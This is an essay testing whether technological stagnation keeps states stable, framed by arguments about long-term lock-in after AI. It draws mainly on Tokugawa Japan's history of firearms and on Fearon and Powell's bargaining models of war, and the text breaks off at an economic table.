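# Does technological stagnation bring political stability? The evidence of Tokugawa Japan, pharaonic Egypt, Byzantium and other long-lived states

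## What does it mean to say that stagnation brings stability?

Technological stasis is a long period in which the techniques a society uses in war, farming and communication change little. Something close to it was normal for most of recorded history, and some states lasted for centuries under it. The Tokugawa shoguns, who were military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. Pharaohs ruled Egypt for most of three thousand years, with interruptions. The Byzantine Empire, originally the eastern half of the Roman Empire, outlived the western half by almost a thousand years. Cases like these suggest that slow technical change and durable government go together, and some writers on the far future now rely on a version of that idea.

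The strongest version of the idea is that political orders break down because something new disrupts them, and that over the long run most of these disruptions are inventions or result from inventions, such as a new weapon, crop or way of spreading ideas. A society with nothing left to invent would permanently lose that source of instability. Nothing would then shift the division of power it had at that point, including any division between people and AI systems, and that division could last as long as the society itself.

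Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which every major technology already exists. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay on whether human-level AI would let institutions last for millions of years, argue that new technologies would no longer change values after that point. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the broader claim in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that innovations have often upset existing power structures, and that such upsets would become rarer as fewer discoveries remained and would end at maturity. These writers also rely on other conditions, such as an end to ageing or a single power that dominates the world, so history can test only one part of what they expect.

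Stasis is also a weaker condition than maturity. A society whose own techniques stand still may have inventive neighbours, whose ships and guns can arrive at any time, and its people cannot know that the next century will resemble the last. If a static state fell to a better-armed invader, that would be poor evidence against the claim about maturity, since at maturity no invader would have new techniques. A static state that fell apart from within, without any new technique appearing, would be much better evidence.

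### Plato's Egypt and Marx's villages

Praise for a society that does not change goes back at least to Plato's *Laws*. Its main speaker, a visitor from Athens, says that the Egyptians long ago drew up a list of good postures and tunes, posted it in their temples, and forbade painters and musicians to depart from it. As a result, he says, works of ten thousand years ago are "no whit better or worse" than those of his own day (R. G. Bury's translation, 1926). He insists that he means the number literally, but it is an exaggeration, since pharaohs had ruled a united Egypt for less than three thousand years. He calls the achievement worthy of a great legislator, though he allows that other things in Egypt are bad.

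In Plato's story about Egyptian art and music, the authorities were strong enough to forbid novelty, and the forms stayed the same as a result. Citing Egypt to show that stasis produces order therefore reverses cause and effect in his account.

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx separated technological stagnation from political stability. He described Indian villages that made nearly everything they needed and supported a smith, a potter, a barber and a dozen or so others at common expense. When the population grew, some of the villagers founded a new village on the same plan, and when a disaster destroyed a village, another sprang up on the same spot with the same name. Marx thought this simplicity explained the "unchangeableness of Asiatic societies", which he contrasted with "the constant dissolution and refounding of Asiatic States". He was generalising from Indian villages to a continent,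 and whether the remark fits China depends on the history of its dynasties. But if he was even roughly right, a society can keep the same techniques for centuries while its governments repeatedly fall and are replaced.

### How stasis might steady a state

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have brought down governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies or forms of organisation that favour new values, and rebellion from within. Only the third plainly involves invention, and leaders would age and die even in a static society. For the strong claim to hold, technology must also have helped cause many of the invasions and rebellions. It could have done so by shifting military power, enriching new groups or helping new values spread.

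The argument about military power is the best developed. War destroys lives, crops and treasure, so two rulers who quarrel over a province could always do better by dividing it according to their strength than by fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rulers who understand this fight anyway. Part of his answer is that they hide their strength and bluff about it. Another part is the commitment problem, in which a ruler whose side is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. His declining rival can see that every future bargain will be worse than today's, and may do better to fight at once. In Fearon's account, the declining ruler may fight even if he expects no later attack, because he fears the peace he will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger.

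Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power must be. In the simplest case two rulers share a prize worth 1 in every period. Either can fight for it, and the winner takes everything, but war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize for good. The rising ruler's chance of winning is *p* today and will be *p* + Δ from the next period on. After the shift he will accept no less than (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) per period, because he could expect that much from fighting. Peace therefore leaves his rival at most 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) per period, whereas war today would bring the rival (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) on average. The rising ruler can sweeten peace by giving up the whole prize for the current period, but one period's gift counts for little with someone who looks far ahead. For very patient rulers, the declining one fights if

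Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

that is, if what he gains by fighting now instead of later exceeds what the war destroys.

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize and the rising ruler has a 30% chance of winning today. His rival expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period from fighting now. If the rising ruler's chance is about to reach 50%, peace leaves the rival 0.60 per period, so the rival keeps the peace. If it is about to reach 60%, peace leaves the rival only 0.52, so he fights.

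The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose both rulers value each period 5% less than the one before. If the rise from 30% to 60% happens in a single period, peace is worth at most about 0.54 to the declining ruler, still less than war. If the same rise is spread evenly over ten periods, the rising ruler has ten periods in which to buy off his rival, and peace can be worth as much as 0.71. Bargaining fails when power shifts too fast for today's concessions to compensate, and rulers who fight with the same weapons and tactics as their grandfathers should seldom face such abrupt shifts. Powell shows that the same logic covers models of coups and civil wars, in which a faction uses force to secure its share while it still can.

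Weapons are only one source of such shifts. Powell also names uneven economic growth and political development. A chief who unites quarrelling tribes, for example, can double his army without any new weapons. Powell also argues that rulers may go to war without any such shift, because arming forever to deter a rival would cost more than one attempt to destroy him.

A large advantage to whoever strikes first can also make peace unstable. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who have no sheriff to keep them apart. If the advantage exceeds the combined costs of fighting, at least one of them would gain by breaking any peace agreement. Stagnation in military technology would make this danger permanent, because it preserves the existing balance between attack and defence even if that balance favours attack. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since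 the leaders of 1914 had already lived at peace with the same military technology.

Stagnation probably reduces bluffing and misjudgement, because rivals who have used the same arms for generations have a fair idea of each other's strength. By contrast, when Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders thought their own victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Fearon attributes much of the gap to the Japanese knowing more than the Russians did about a decade of reform and training in the Japanese army.

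Technical change also makes new people rich. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1963 that rapid growth destabilises countries, when officials in Washington blamed instability on poverty. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay that borrows Olson's title, sets out his reasoning. Growth lifts some groups and ruins others, and both cause trouble because they have lost their old place in society. The rising groups have economic power without the prestige and political power that used to go with it. The losers may be a majority even while average income rises, because investment reduces current consumption, a few large gains can raise the average while the median falls, and prices rise faster than wages. Growth also draws people into cities, where agitators can reach them easily. Olson's examples included Russia in the last years of the tsars and Cuba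 before Castro.

The essay calls Olson "at least half right" but rejects some of his evidence, such as the rising Communist vote in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, when the Communists controlled the elections. Japan and West Germany grew very fast after 1945 without upheaval, which the essay attributes to clear rules that the Allies had largely imposed. It makes a similar point about nineteenth-century Britain. If so, growth is dangerous mainly where institutions cannot cope with it.

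A second gap between Olson's argument and the claim about stasis is that Olson was writing about growth, and a society can enrich newcomers through trade or conquest without inventing anything. The gains from invention also do not always go to newcomers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI that accelerates its own progress, suggests that rapid technological change might give political elites a temporary spike in power, which they could use to capture institutions. On that view, a halt to invention protects institutions from capture by rulers, in addition to protecting rulers from upstarts.

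The argument about values has the least support. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer two main examples. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Both are plausible, but values also spread without new technology. Arab armies carried Islam from Arabia to Spain within a century, and its preachers relied on recitation and manuscripts, as their rivals did.

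### Three kinds of stability

Much of the disagreement about long-lived states comes from the word "stable", which people use to mean at least three things. The first is polity survival, which means that a polity (any society with a government, from a kingdom to an empire) continues to exist as a sovereign body. The second is ruler security, which means that rulers keep office until they die naturally or give way to a lawful successor. The third is civil peace, which means that there is little organised violence inside the polity.

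The Byzantine Empire survived for more than a thousand years, yet rivals killed, blinded or deposed many of its emperors. A coup in the palace could leave the provinces quiet. The empire was one of the most stable states on record if stability is measured by how long a state lasts, but one of the least stable if it is measured by how often rulers are violently removed.

Different arguments for stasis concern different ones of these kinds of stability. A steady military balance between neighbours bears on polity survival, and a steady balance between a ruler and his generals bears on ruler security. The rise and ruin of social groups matters most for civil peace. Plato's statues and Marx's villages are not examples of any of the three, because a style or a way of life can outlast the state that protected it. MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than whether any particular regime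 does, so the survival of an empire is only indirect evidence for his view.

### Four readings of the same history

Suppose a state lasted three centuries and its techniques barely changed. One reading is that stasis caused the stability, by the routes just described.

Stability may also cause stagnation. Long peace removes the reason to improve weapons, and rulers may suppress inventions that threaten them. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) modeled political elites who block new technology because it erodes the advantages of being in office and makes their replacement more likely. In the model, elites are unlikely to block development when they face intense political competition or are highly entrenched. Those in between are more likely to, because they have a position worth protecting and some chance of losing it. This complicates the picture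 of an all-powerful ruler who keeps his society from changing, since a ruler that secure has little to fear from new technology. Causation could also run in both directions, with rulers blocking inventions to stay in power and staying in power partly because they blocked them.

A third factor may have produced both stagnation and stability. A sea or a desert keeps out foreign armies and foreign techniques, so an isolated state could be both technologically stagnant and long-lived without either causing the other.

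Long-lived states may also have lasted by luck. If every state had a 1% chance of ending in any given year (its hazard rate), about eight in a hundred would still be standing after 250 years. Historians who write about those eight will find things they have in common, and may take them for causes. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons from cases chosen because they lasted. Measuring it properly requires a large sample of states that includes short-lived ones.

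Two checks help to separate these readings in a single case. The first is to compare the long-lived state with a society that had similar techniques but a different political fate. If both farmed, fought and wrote in much the same way and only one held together, slow technical change cannot explain the difference. The second is to look at the moments when a new technique arrived and see whether order weakened, and if so, how.

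| Reading | The matched society | When new techniques arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Stasis caused stability | Is about as stable, since its techniques are as static | Order weakens, through arms, new wealth or new ideas |
| Stability caused stasis | Can be unstable; techniques slow down only where order comes first | Rulers ban or control them, or nobody wants them, and order holds |
| A third factor caused both | Lacks the factor, such as a protective sea | Order fails if the barrier has gone, and may hold if it has not |
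| Luck and survivorship bias | Differs in no consistent way | No consistent pattern |

Neither check is conclusive. No two societies match exactly, and a single static society that fell apart would refute the claim that stasis is enough for stability, but not the weaker claim that it helps. New techniques also rarely arrive without other pressures. The traders, missionaries or navies that bring a new gun also make demands, and if the government collapses soon afterwards, the cause may be the gun, the demands or an earlier weakness.

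## Did Tokugawa Japan give up the gun?

Tokugawa Japan is the best-known example of a state that supposedly chose technological stasis. Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, made the case famous in his short 1979 book, *Giving Up the Gun*. In his account, the government withdrew a decisive weapon, went back to the sword and then had more than two centuries of peace. If that is what happened, it strongly supports the idea that halting military innovation keeps order.

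Perrin's account starts in 1543, when Portuguese traders reached the island of Tanegashima, off southern Japan, with matchlocks, guns that fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. The island's lord bought two at once and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry in charge of tourism. Japan was in the middle of a century of civil war, and the copies spread fast. *A Giant Step Back*, Watt's (1979) review of Perrin's book, repeats the book's figures of 10,000 gunners in one army by 1575 and 40,000 landed in Korea about twenty years later. Perrin believed that by then the Japanese probably surpassed every European nation in the number and quality of their guns and in their skill with them.

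Perrin wrote that from 1603 the shoguns made gun-making a state monopoly and permitted only a tiny output, and people gradually stopped using guns. He thought the main reason was the hostility of the samurai, the hereditary warriors. They had spent their lives mastering the sword, spear and bow, and they hated facing peasants who could quickly learn to shoot.

Perrin thought this disproved the belief that people will inevitably use any technology they have, and gave the altering of DNA as an example. He also thought Japan had shown that a prosperous and civilised life doesn't require economic growth. An essay in the Nippon Foundation's online library quotes him offering Japan's experiment as "a model for the whole world" in controlling nuclear weapons. Watt enjoyed the book but doubted these lessons because the events took place in a closed feudal country during a long peace.

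Jared Diamond retold the story in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) and added that it could happen only in a place like Japan, because a European country that gave up firearms would soon have lost to neighbours who had kept them. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, calls Tokugawa Japan a natural laboratory for a similar reason, since it was about as close to an enclosed system as a complex society gets.

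Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) finds that opposing sides in the literature on gun control rely on the story that Tokugawa Japan gave up the gun. Michael Ashkenazi, a researcher on small arms, concluded from it that governments should foster an ethos in which guns seem dishonourable. David Kopel, an American advocate of gun rights, cites it as evidence that disarming a population takes a dictatorship. Enomoto thinks both are wrong to believe that Japan gave up the gun.

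### The sword hunt on paper and in practice

Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s. Tsukamoto Manabu published a study of Tokugawa gun policy in 1983, Fujiki Hisashi re-examined the disarmament of the villages, and Takei Kōichi published a book in 2010 whose title means "The farmers who did not let go of their guns". In English, Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) used village archives from the countryside around Edo (now Tokyo), the shoguns' capital, and found guns "surprisingly common" there.

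The story of disarmament rests partly on the "sword hunt" of 1588, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified Japan before the Tokugawa took over, ordered villagers to surrender their weapons. The first article of his order lists swords, short swords, bows, spears, firearms and any other arms, but the second mentions only swords and short swords. Enomoto, following Fujiki, argues that officials mostly acted on the narrower version. In Kaga province they took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns, according to *Tools and regalia*, Galindo García's 2026 survey of firearms in the Tokugawa period. In the district of Senboku in 1590, they took 26 guns and nearly 3,000 blades.

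Lists like these could also mean that villagers had few guns to hand over, but Hideyoshi's government let some villagers keep firearms to hunt the boar, deer and monkeys that ate their crops. In three areas near his castle, it seems to have banned firing guns, but it did not ban owning them. He mainly wanted to stop villagers wearing swords in public, because a pair of swords marked a man as a warrior.

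Lords did not enforce even that rule consistently. Hosokawa Tadatoshi, lord of Kokura in the south-west, allowed villagers to wear both long and short swords in 1624. In 1633, after the shogunate had moved him to Kumamoto, he required ordinary villagers to wear short swords and fined those who did not.

### Counting the guns

Hosokawa also counted firearms. Villagers in the main parts of Kumamoto held 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, an increase during the decades when, according to Perrin, guns were disappearing. On Shiiba mountain, further south, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In Matsumoto, a lord's domain in the central mountains, villagers held more than 1,000 guns in 1687 and the lord's warriors only 200. These figures do not give an average for Japan, because they come only from places with surviving counts, and Shiiba was hunting country.

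One estimate is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation nationwide. Howell points out that its author worked from the number of samurai, so the true figure could be far higher. Nobody has a reliable earlier figure to measure a decline against. The Portuguese traveller Fernão Mendes Pinto put the number at 300,000 in 1556, which is hard to believe only thirteen years after the landing at Tanegashima.

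The shoguns did nevertheless take many guns away. Of the 1,040 guns found in Matsumoto, according to Galindo García, officials approved 439 for frightening animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence, and confiscated the other 500. In the larger domain of Kishū they approved about 7,000 and confiscated 8,013. Officials were therefore confiscating about half the guns they found as well as registering them, though the approved guns in Matsumoto still outnumbered the warriors' guns by more than two to one.

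### Licences for villagers

The shogunate's gun rules began around Edo and grew out of fear of bandits and *rōnin* (masterless samurai). In 1657 it restricted guns in the region to hunting in the mountains and protecting crops, and in 1661 it told lords there to license hunters and confiscate other guns. The fifth shogun, Tsunayoshi, extended these controls nationwide in the 1680s as part of his laws on compassion for living things. Farmers who borrowed a gun to scare animals were supposed to fire it without a ball, and only licensed hunters could shoot to kill. In the 1720s the shogun Yoshimune relaxed these limits and allowed live ammunition.

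Villages did most of the daily work of controlling guns. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord, who lent it for a season or a year under a licence written on a wooden tag. The domain kept a register, and the village decided who could be trusted with a gun. Enomoto describes one man who asked to keep his gun for another year, but his neighbours judged him selfish and gave it to somebody else. Villagers also sealed some disused guns, and villages had to report repairs and replacements to keep the register accurate.

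Howell's archives include records from one such village, Sanbagawa, in the hills north-west of Edo. In 1729 a gunsmith charged its headman more than eleven gold coins for repairing 35 guns, seven of which needed new barrels. In 1839, when the shogunate sent inspectors to look for unregistered guns, the villagers first counted 94 weapons of all kinds and then found six more. Inspectors discovered hidden guns in 498 villages in the region around Edo. Galindo García attributes many of these guns to the licensing system, because applications were slow and uncertain and farmers who needed a gun bought one illegally instead. In most cases officials registered the guns without punishing their owners.

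### The rise, fall and recovery of gun-making

The shogunate controlled lords' access to guns mainly through the gunsmiths. In 1607 Tokugawa Ieyasu, the founder of the regime, made Nagahama, where the Kunitomo gunsmiths worked, the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. The smiths could not move to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without reporting it to Edo. The shogunate paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that poverty would not tempt them into unauthorised sales.

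This monopoly cannot have been complete, because the port of Sakai, near Osaka, kept making guns in larger numbers. Its smiths could produce about 290 a year in the 1620s. Galindo García gives 3,883 guns for 1653 and 2,483 for 1657. In *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*, a paper on Sakai's blade-smiths and gunsmiths, Yabuta (2023) cautions that the town's figures for 1652 to 1694 count orders, not finished guns, and do not separate new guns from repairs. The decline is still clear, since orders had fallen below 500 a year by the Genroku era (1688–1704).

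Galindo García gives two incompatible figures for that era, about 500 guns in one passage and fewer than 50 in another. The larger one fits Yabuta's evidence. Sakai had 70 to 100 gunsmithing houses at the time, so 500 orders a year meant only five to seven for each house, and 50 would have meant less than one.

Galindo García reports 387 guns at Nagahama for 1625–1673 and 284 for 1706–1714 and calls this a fall. If those were totals for each period, output would have risen from about 8 guns a year to more than 30. The fall makes sense only if they are yearly figures, which would make it about a quarter. Galindo García then adds them together to get 671 guns for ninety years, which makes the trade look far smaller than it was.

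For most of the next half-century the Sakai smiths lived by repairing old guns. Yabuta found figures for sixteen of the years between 1708 and 1742. New guns appear in only four of those years, in batches of 30 to 50, while repairs usually came in batches of 40 to 120. Lords were sending in guns from the civil wars to be restored after a century in castle storehouses. They probably would not have paid for this if they had given up the gun.

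The smiths had to tell the authorities who was buying their guns. Under a pledge of 1696, they immediately reported any order for a gun firing a ball of about 38 grams or more, and reported orders for smaller guns once a month. In 1743 the shogunate's commander at Osaka castle heard that two Sakai smiths had taken an order from the lord of Himeji for 800 new guns. Officials summoned the smiths and established that the order was for 250 repairs. From then on, any order for 50 guns or more required a written statement. *宝暦二年「鉄炮御断控」* (Yabuta 2024), an introduction to a gunsmith's order book that begins in 1752, describes the reporting system as a way for the shogunate to watch what lords were repairing and buying. The order book lists every gun's calibre, barrel length and customer, and the customers include villagers as well as samurai.

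The alarm over Himeji shows a limit to the argument that static weapons keep the peace. Powell's model predicts trouble when one side's strength is about to jump, and a lord who bought 800 matchlocks would have become stronger without anybody inventing anything. The shogunate therefore had to watch how many guns its lords bought, even though gun design was standing still. Its reporting system may also have helped because, in Fearon's account, rulers go to war partly when they misjudge each other's strength, and the shogunate knew fairly well what its lords were ordering from Sakai.

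In 1746 the shogunate let the Sakai smiths make guns for hunters and farmers, and orders began to recover. The Inoue family of gunsmiths went from about 30 new guns a year in the 1750s to more than 200 by the early 1840s. Sakai as a whole passed 1,500 in 1861–63, well short of the 1653 figure. Yabuta links this revival to the shogunate's encouragement of military training from the late eighteenth century and to alarm about Russian ships in the north. Samurai households ordered most of the additional guns, although villagers bought more too. Japanese lords were therefore rearming with guns in the last century of Tokugawa rule, when, by Perrin's account, guns had long since disappeared.

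### Why lords and villagers held their fire

Fear of punishment partly explains why people so seldom shot each other if guns were common. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, and threatened to wipe out the whole village if they did. Some villages that owned hundreds of weapons kept them out of local disputes because they feared the government's response. Villagers also had less reason to go about armed once they could rely on their lord to pursue robbers and aggressive neighbours.

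Protests against lords followed a different and partly unwritten rule. Villagers who wanted lower taxes would march in large numbers, sometimes with guns, but they fired them only as signals. Lords generally did not shoot at them. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate forbade lords to fire on protesters unless the protesters had used guns first. Fujiki and Takei infer from this conduct that the two sides had a tacit agreement. Nobody has found a written pact, so the inference depends on how consistently each side behaved.

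Both sides had good reasons to follow such a rule. Villagers were bargaining for concessions from their lord and rarely wanted to overthrow him. If a lord shot his own farmers, they would stop accepting his right to rule. Galindo García adds that a lord could keep a peaceful protest from becoming a scandal at Edo, but a small war would expose him to the shogun's judgement. Both sides also remembered a case in which the rule had been broken.

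In 1637 an estimated 14,000 villagers in the domains of Shimabara and Karatsu, in the far south-west, rose against their lords, and both sides shot to kill. The shogunate sent about 120,000 men with cannon but struggled to defeat the rebels, possibly because many of them were practised shots who hunted animals around their fields. Some 37,000 people, fighters and their families, are said to have died when the army won.

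The weapons collected afterwards show how well armed these villages were. Few rebels in Karatsu's territory had survived, but its lord still confiscated 324 guns and 1,450 swords and short swords from them. The shogunate then removed him for failing to prevent the rising and appointed a new lord, who gave the guns and other weapons back to the villagers as soon as he took office in 1639. He evidently thought that leaving farmers without guns would cause more problems than letting them have guns, even in a place that had just rebelled.

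The rising of 1637 is the strongest evidence against the view that Japan was peaceful because its people had no means of fighting. They still had much the same guns during the next two centuries but chose not to fight with them. The restraint came from village supervision, the threat of punishment and what each side stood to lose by using guns.

As the market economy spread in the nineteenth century, more farmers lost their land, and some joined armed gangs. According to Howell, villagers around Edo began to think of guns as weapons instead of farm tools in the 1840s. Neighbouring villages collected their guns and drove gangs out by force, and local officials rewarded them and encouraged them to form patrols. The guns were mostly old matchlocks, many of them inherited along with their licences. Farmers had used such guns to protect crops a century earlier, and they became weapons because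 society had changed. Static technology therefore did not guarantee civil peace.

### What did stand still

Perrin was right that Japanese gun design barely changed. European armies moved from matchlocks to flintlocks, which ignite the powder with a spark instead of a burning cord, and then to percussion guns and rifles. People in Japan knew of flintlocks from 1643, and a Dutch captain presented one to Yoshimune in 1721, but the guns remained diplomatic gifts and objects of study. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, notes that tactics also diverged, with European gunners training to fire together in formation and Japanese gunners concentrating on individual marksmanship.

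Perrin's explanation is weaker than his observation, because samurai did not look down on guns. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls on the art of shooting, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo. Ieyasu was known as an excellent shot. Galindo García finds other reasons for the lack of change. Warriors spent money on decorating guns to display their rank, farmers needed guns only good enough to scare a boar, and smiths worked under rules that left them little to gain from a new design. Peace mattered too, since nobody was losing battles for lack of better guns.

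In the 1840s samurai did shift their orders towards bigger guns, including some that fired a ball of about 375 grams, but these were larger versions of a familiar weapon. By then Britain had beaten China in the Opium War, and some Japanese officers were studying Western drill and Dutch muskets. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 Western-style guns at Edo, and its contractors had finished 8,000 by 1861. The newest foreign rifles were already better than these. In a British trial that Hoya cites, twenty men fired at a large target 300 yards away. They hit it with 16% of their shots from percussion muskets and 55% from Minié rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet.

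In 1865 the southern domain of Satsuma held its own firearms trial in front of its lord. A matchlock master and his best pupils fired at a metal target 200 yards away. Most of their shots missed, and the hits left only faint white marks. An eleven-year-old boy then fired an American breech-loading rifle at the same target, and every bullet went halfway through the metal. In 1867 and 1868, as the shogunate fell, Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns from foreign merchants at Nagasaki, and none of these purchases had to be entered in a Sakai gunsmith's order book.

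## What kept the Tokugawa peace, and what ended it?

Enomoto shows that villagers and warriors kept their guns throughout the Tokugawa period, so disarmament cannot explain why the lords stopped fighting each other. Japan had similar techniques in the century before the Tokugawa, when war was almost constant, which is evidence against slow technical change as the explanation.

### War without new weapons

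Slow-changing weapons and isolation together were not enough to keep civil peace in Japan before the Tokugawa. In 1467, under an earlier dynasty of shoguns, rival lords went to war in Kyoto over the succession. The dynasty never recovered its authority, and the fighting spread through the provinces. It had lasted 76 years, with local pauses, when Portuguese matchlocks reached Tanegashima in 1543. By then armies had grown and relied more on foot soldiers, and a few had crude Chinese-style handguns, but most men still fought with bows, spears and swords. The sea protected Japan from invaders in those years as well as it did later.

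Estimates of farm yields also don't suggest that farming was more static in the peaceful period than in the violent one. Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues (2018), in *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874*, used land records, wages and population counts to reconstruct the Japanese economy over eleven centuries. They estimate that the harvest from a given area of land rose by about 0.12% a year between 1450 and 1600, which includes nearly all the civil wars, and by about 0.10% a year between 1600 and 1846, which was nearly all peaceful. The first rate is rough, because the likely error in the medieval figures is about as large as the whole increase.

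Guns did not prolong the disorder either. Hideyoshi forced the last independent lords to submit by 1590, Ieyasu beat his main rivals at Sekigahara in 1600, and the Tokugawa army destroyed the stronghold of Hideyoshi's heirs at Osaka in 1615. Guns may well have helped the winners, since a lord with rich land and a gunsmithing town could equip a far larger force than his neighbours. Changes in government mattered too. Bassino and colleagues describe how lords fighting for survival took direct control of land that temples, shrines and aristocrats had managed through layers of middlemen. Famines fell from about one every four years to one every eight, partly because these lords could respond to a bad harvest. The Tokugawa later ruled through the same tightly run domains.

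A major new weapon, the gun, arrived in the middle of a civil war, and peace followed within three generations. This weakens the claim that new weapons undermine order, but it fits Powell's model reasonably well. The gun probably shifted power quickly, and that shift let one side win.

### How the shoguns held the lords

Ieyasu had defeated his rivals but was not strong enough to abolish them. According to Country Studies, a handbook series, he never gained complete control of the western lords. Kim (2003), in *Political Economy and Population Growth in Early Modern Japan*, describes a compromise in which the shogunate, by the middle of the seventeenth century, held about a quarter of the country's land and left the rest to more than 200 hereditary lords who pledged allegiance. Each lord had his own samurai and treasury, and a few large domains acting together could have threatened Edo.

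The shoguns first made this harder by placing relatives and old allies where they could watch and block the lords who had fought against Ieyasu. They also moved lords around and confiscated land. Yang explains in *The Tokugawa Shogunate's Daimyo Kaieki (attainder)* that in principle all land in Japan belonged to the shogun, so he could take back a domain from a lord who broke the law or rebelled. Course notes from Willamette University count 281 transfers in the first fifty years and 213 cases in which a lord lost all or part of his land. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, also gives the figure 213, but for lords who lost their domains entirely, most often because they had no heir. Either way, a lord of that time could not count on keeping his castle or the villages that fed his army.

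These confiscations created a new danger, because a fallen lord's samurai lost their income. In 1651 a group of them plotted against the shogunate, and EBSCO's *Edo Rebellions* reports that government informants gave them away. The shogunate soon relaxed its ban on deathbed adoptions, which let more lords leave an heir. Kim thinks the shogunate largely abandoned confiscation because masterless samurai were disruptive and it had grown more confident. *Constraining the Samurai* (Steele, Paik and Tanaka, 2017) puts removals at fewer than one a year after the mid-seventeenth century. By then a lord could expect his grandson to inherit, and his family would have lost everything in a failed revolt.

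The best-known control was alternate attendance. The shogun required each lord to leave his domain and wait on him in Edo, usually for a year at a time, and to keep his wife and most of his adolescent children there permanently (Vaporis 2005, *Lordly Pageantry*). If a lord rebelled, the shogunate would kill his family and retainers in Edo, according to Steele and colleagues.

Holding hostages is one answer to the commitment problem. A lord who was growing richer could not otherwise have convinced the shogun that he would never use his wealth to fight, so the shogun would have had a reason to strike first. Holding the lord's heir in Edo made that promise believable. The lord's own required attendance in Edo also kept him away from his soldiers for long periods.

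Alternate attendance was expensive. In the domain of Tosa in the nineteenth century, the lord's two establishments and the samurai who staffed them consumed about two-thirds of his revenue. Vaporis estimates that from the early eighteenth century 250,000 to 300,000 people, or 20% to 30% of Edo's population, lived in the lords' compounds there. Whether or not the shoguns meant to drain the lords' treasuries, spending on mansions and processions left the lords less money for war.

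A revolt would also have needed several lords to act together, and the shogunate made that difficult. It forbade lords to fight one another, form alliances or marry their children into each other's families without permission, and it restricted direct communication between them. Inspectors visited the domains, and no lord could put up barriers to stop people travelling through his land.

Foreign trade was the remaining route to guns, money and allies. In 1635 the shogunate forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and lords to build large ships. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639, after a largely Christian rebellion at Shimabara. From 1641 the only European traders were a few Dutch merchants on an artificial island at Nagasaki, a port the shogunate governed directly. Chinese merchants traded there too, and three domains handled dealings with Korea, the Ryukyu islands and the Ainu people of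 the north. Satsuma, which had fought against Ieyasu in 1600, was one of the three and so kept some foreign contact.

In return for obedience on these points, the lords ran their own affairs. They set taxes, judged crimes, kept armies and paid the shogun no regular tax. The Royal Historical Society's *Parades and Power in Early Modern Japan* notes that some scholars call the result a "compound state" of overlapping sovereigns, while others object that the lords' power never matched the shogun's. Roberts (2015), in *Performing the Great Peace*, analyses it through words people used at the time. *Omote* was the ritual face a lord presented to his superiors, *uchi* was the inside he managed himself, and *naisho* was the quiet negotiation between them. When a lord died without a registered heir, for instance, his retainers could report that he was ill and adopt a successor in his name. Officials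 in Edo accepted the fiction, and the domain escaped confiscation. Lords who could quietly get around the rules had less reason to challenge them openly.

### A quiet neighbourhood

These controls don't explain why nobody invaded Japan. Korea also had a long peace with its neighbours, without anything like alternate attendance. Korean kings governed through officials chosen largely by examination, so they had no territorial lords to hold hostage. Korea survived Hideyoshi's invasions in the 1590s and submitted in 1637 to the Manchus, a people from north-east Asia who were about to conquer China. It then faced no foreign invasion until a French fleet attacked in 1866.

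In China the Manchus founded the Qing dynasty, took Beijing in 1644 and completed their conquest in 1683. They went on to fight large wars in Mongolia, Central Asia and Burma, but stayed at peace with Korea and Japan. The most likely explanation for Japan's external peace is therefore regional. Qing rulers had more pressing enemies on land, the Koreans accepted Qing superiority, and no shogun wanted to repeat Hideyoshi's expensive failure in Korea.

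The regional peace does not explain why Japanese lords stopped fighting each other, since invaders had not caused the wars of 1467 to 1615. It did make the shoguns' task easier, because no lord could look to a foreign army for help, and it saved the shoguns money. Moore (1988), in *Japanese Peasant Protests and Revolts in Comparative Historical Perspective*, compares alternate attendance with Louis XIV's policy of keeping French nobles at Versailles. Both policies made nobles live expensively under supervision, but Louis also fought costly wars, and Moore suggests that the shoguns' system may have lasted longer because they did not.

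### Growth without much invention

The civilian economy changed considerably under this order. The table gives estimates from Bassino and colleagues. A koku is about 150 kilograms of rice, roughly what one person ate in a year, and a chō is about one hectare.

| Year | Population (millions) | Farm output (million koku) | Output per chō (koku) | Income per head (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
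| 1450 | 10.1 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 545 |
| 1600 | 17.0 | 25.9 | 10.4 | 667 |
| 1721 | 31.3 | 41.2 | 12.7 | 675 |
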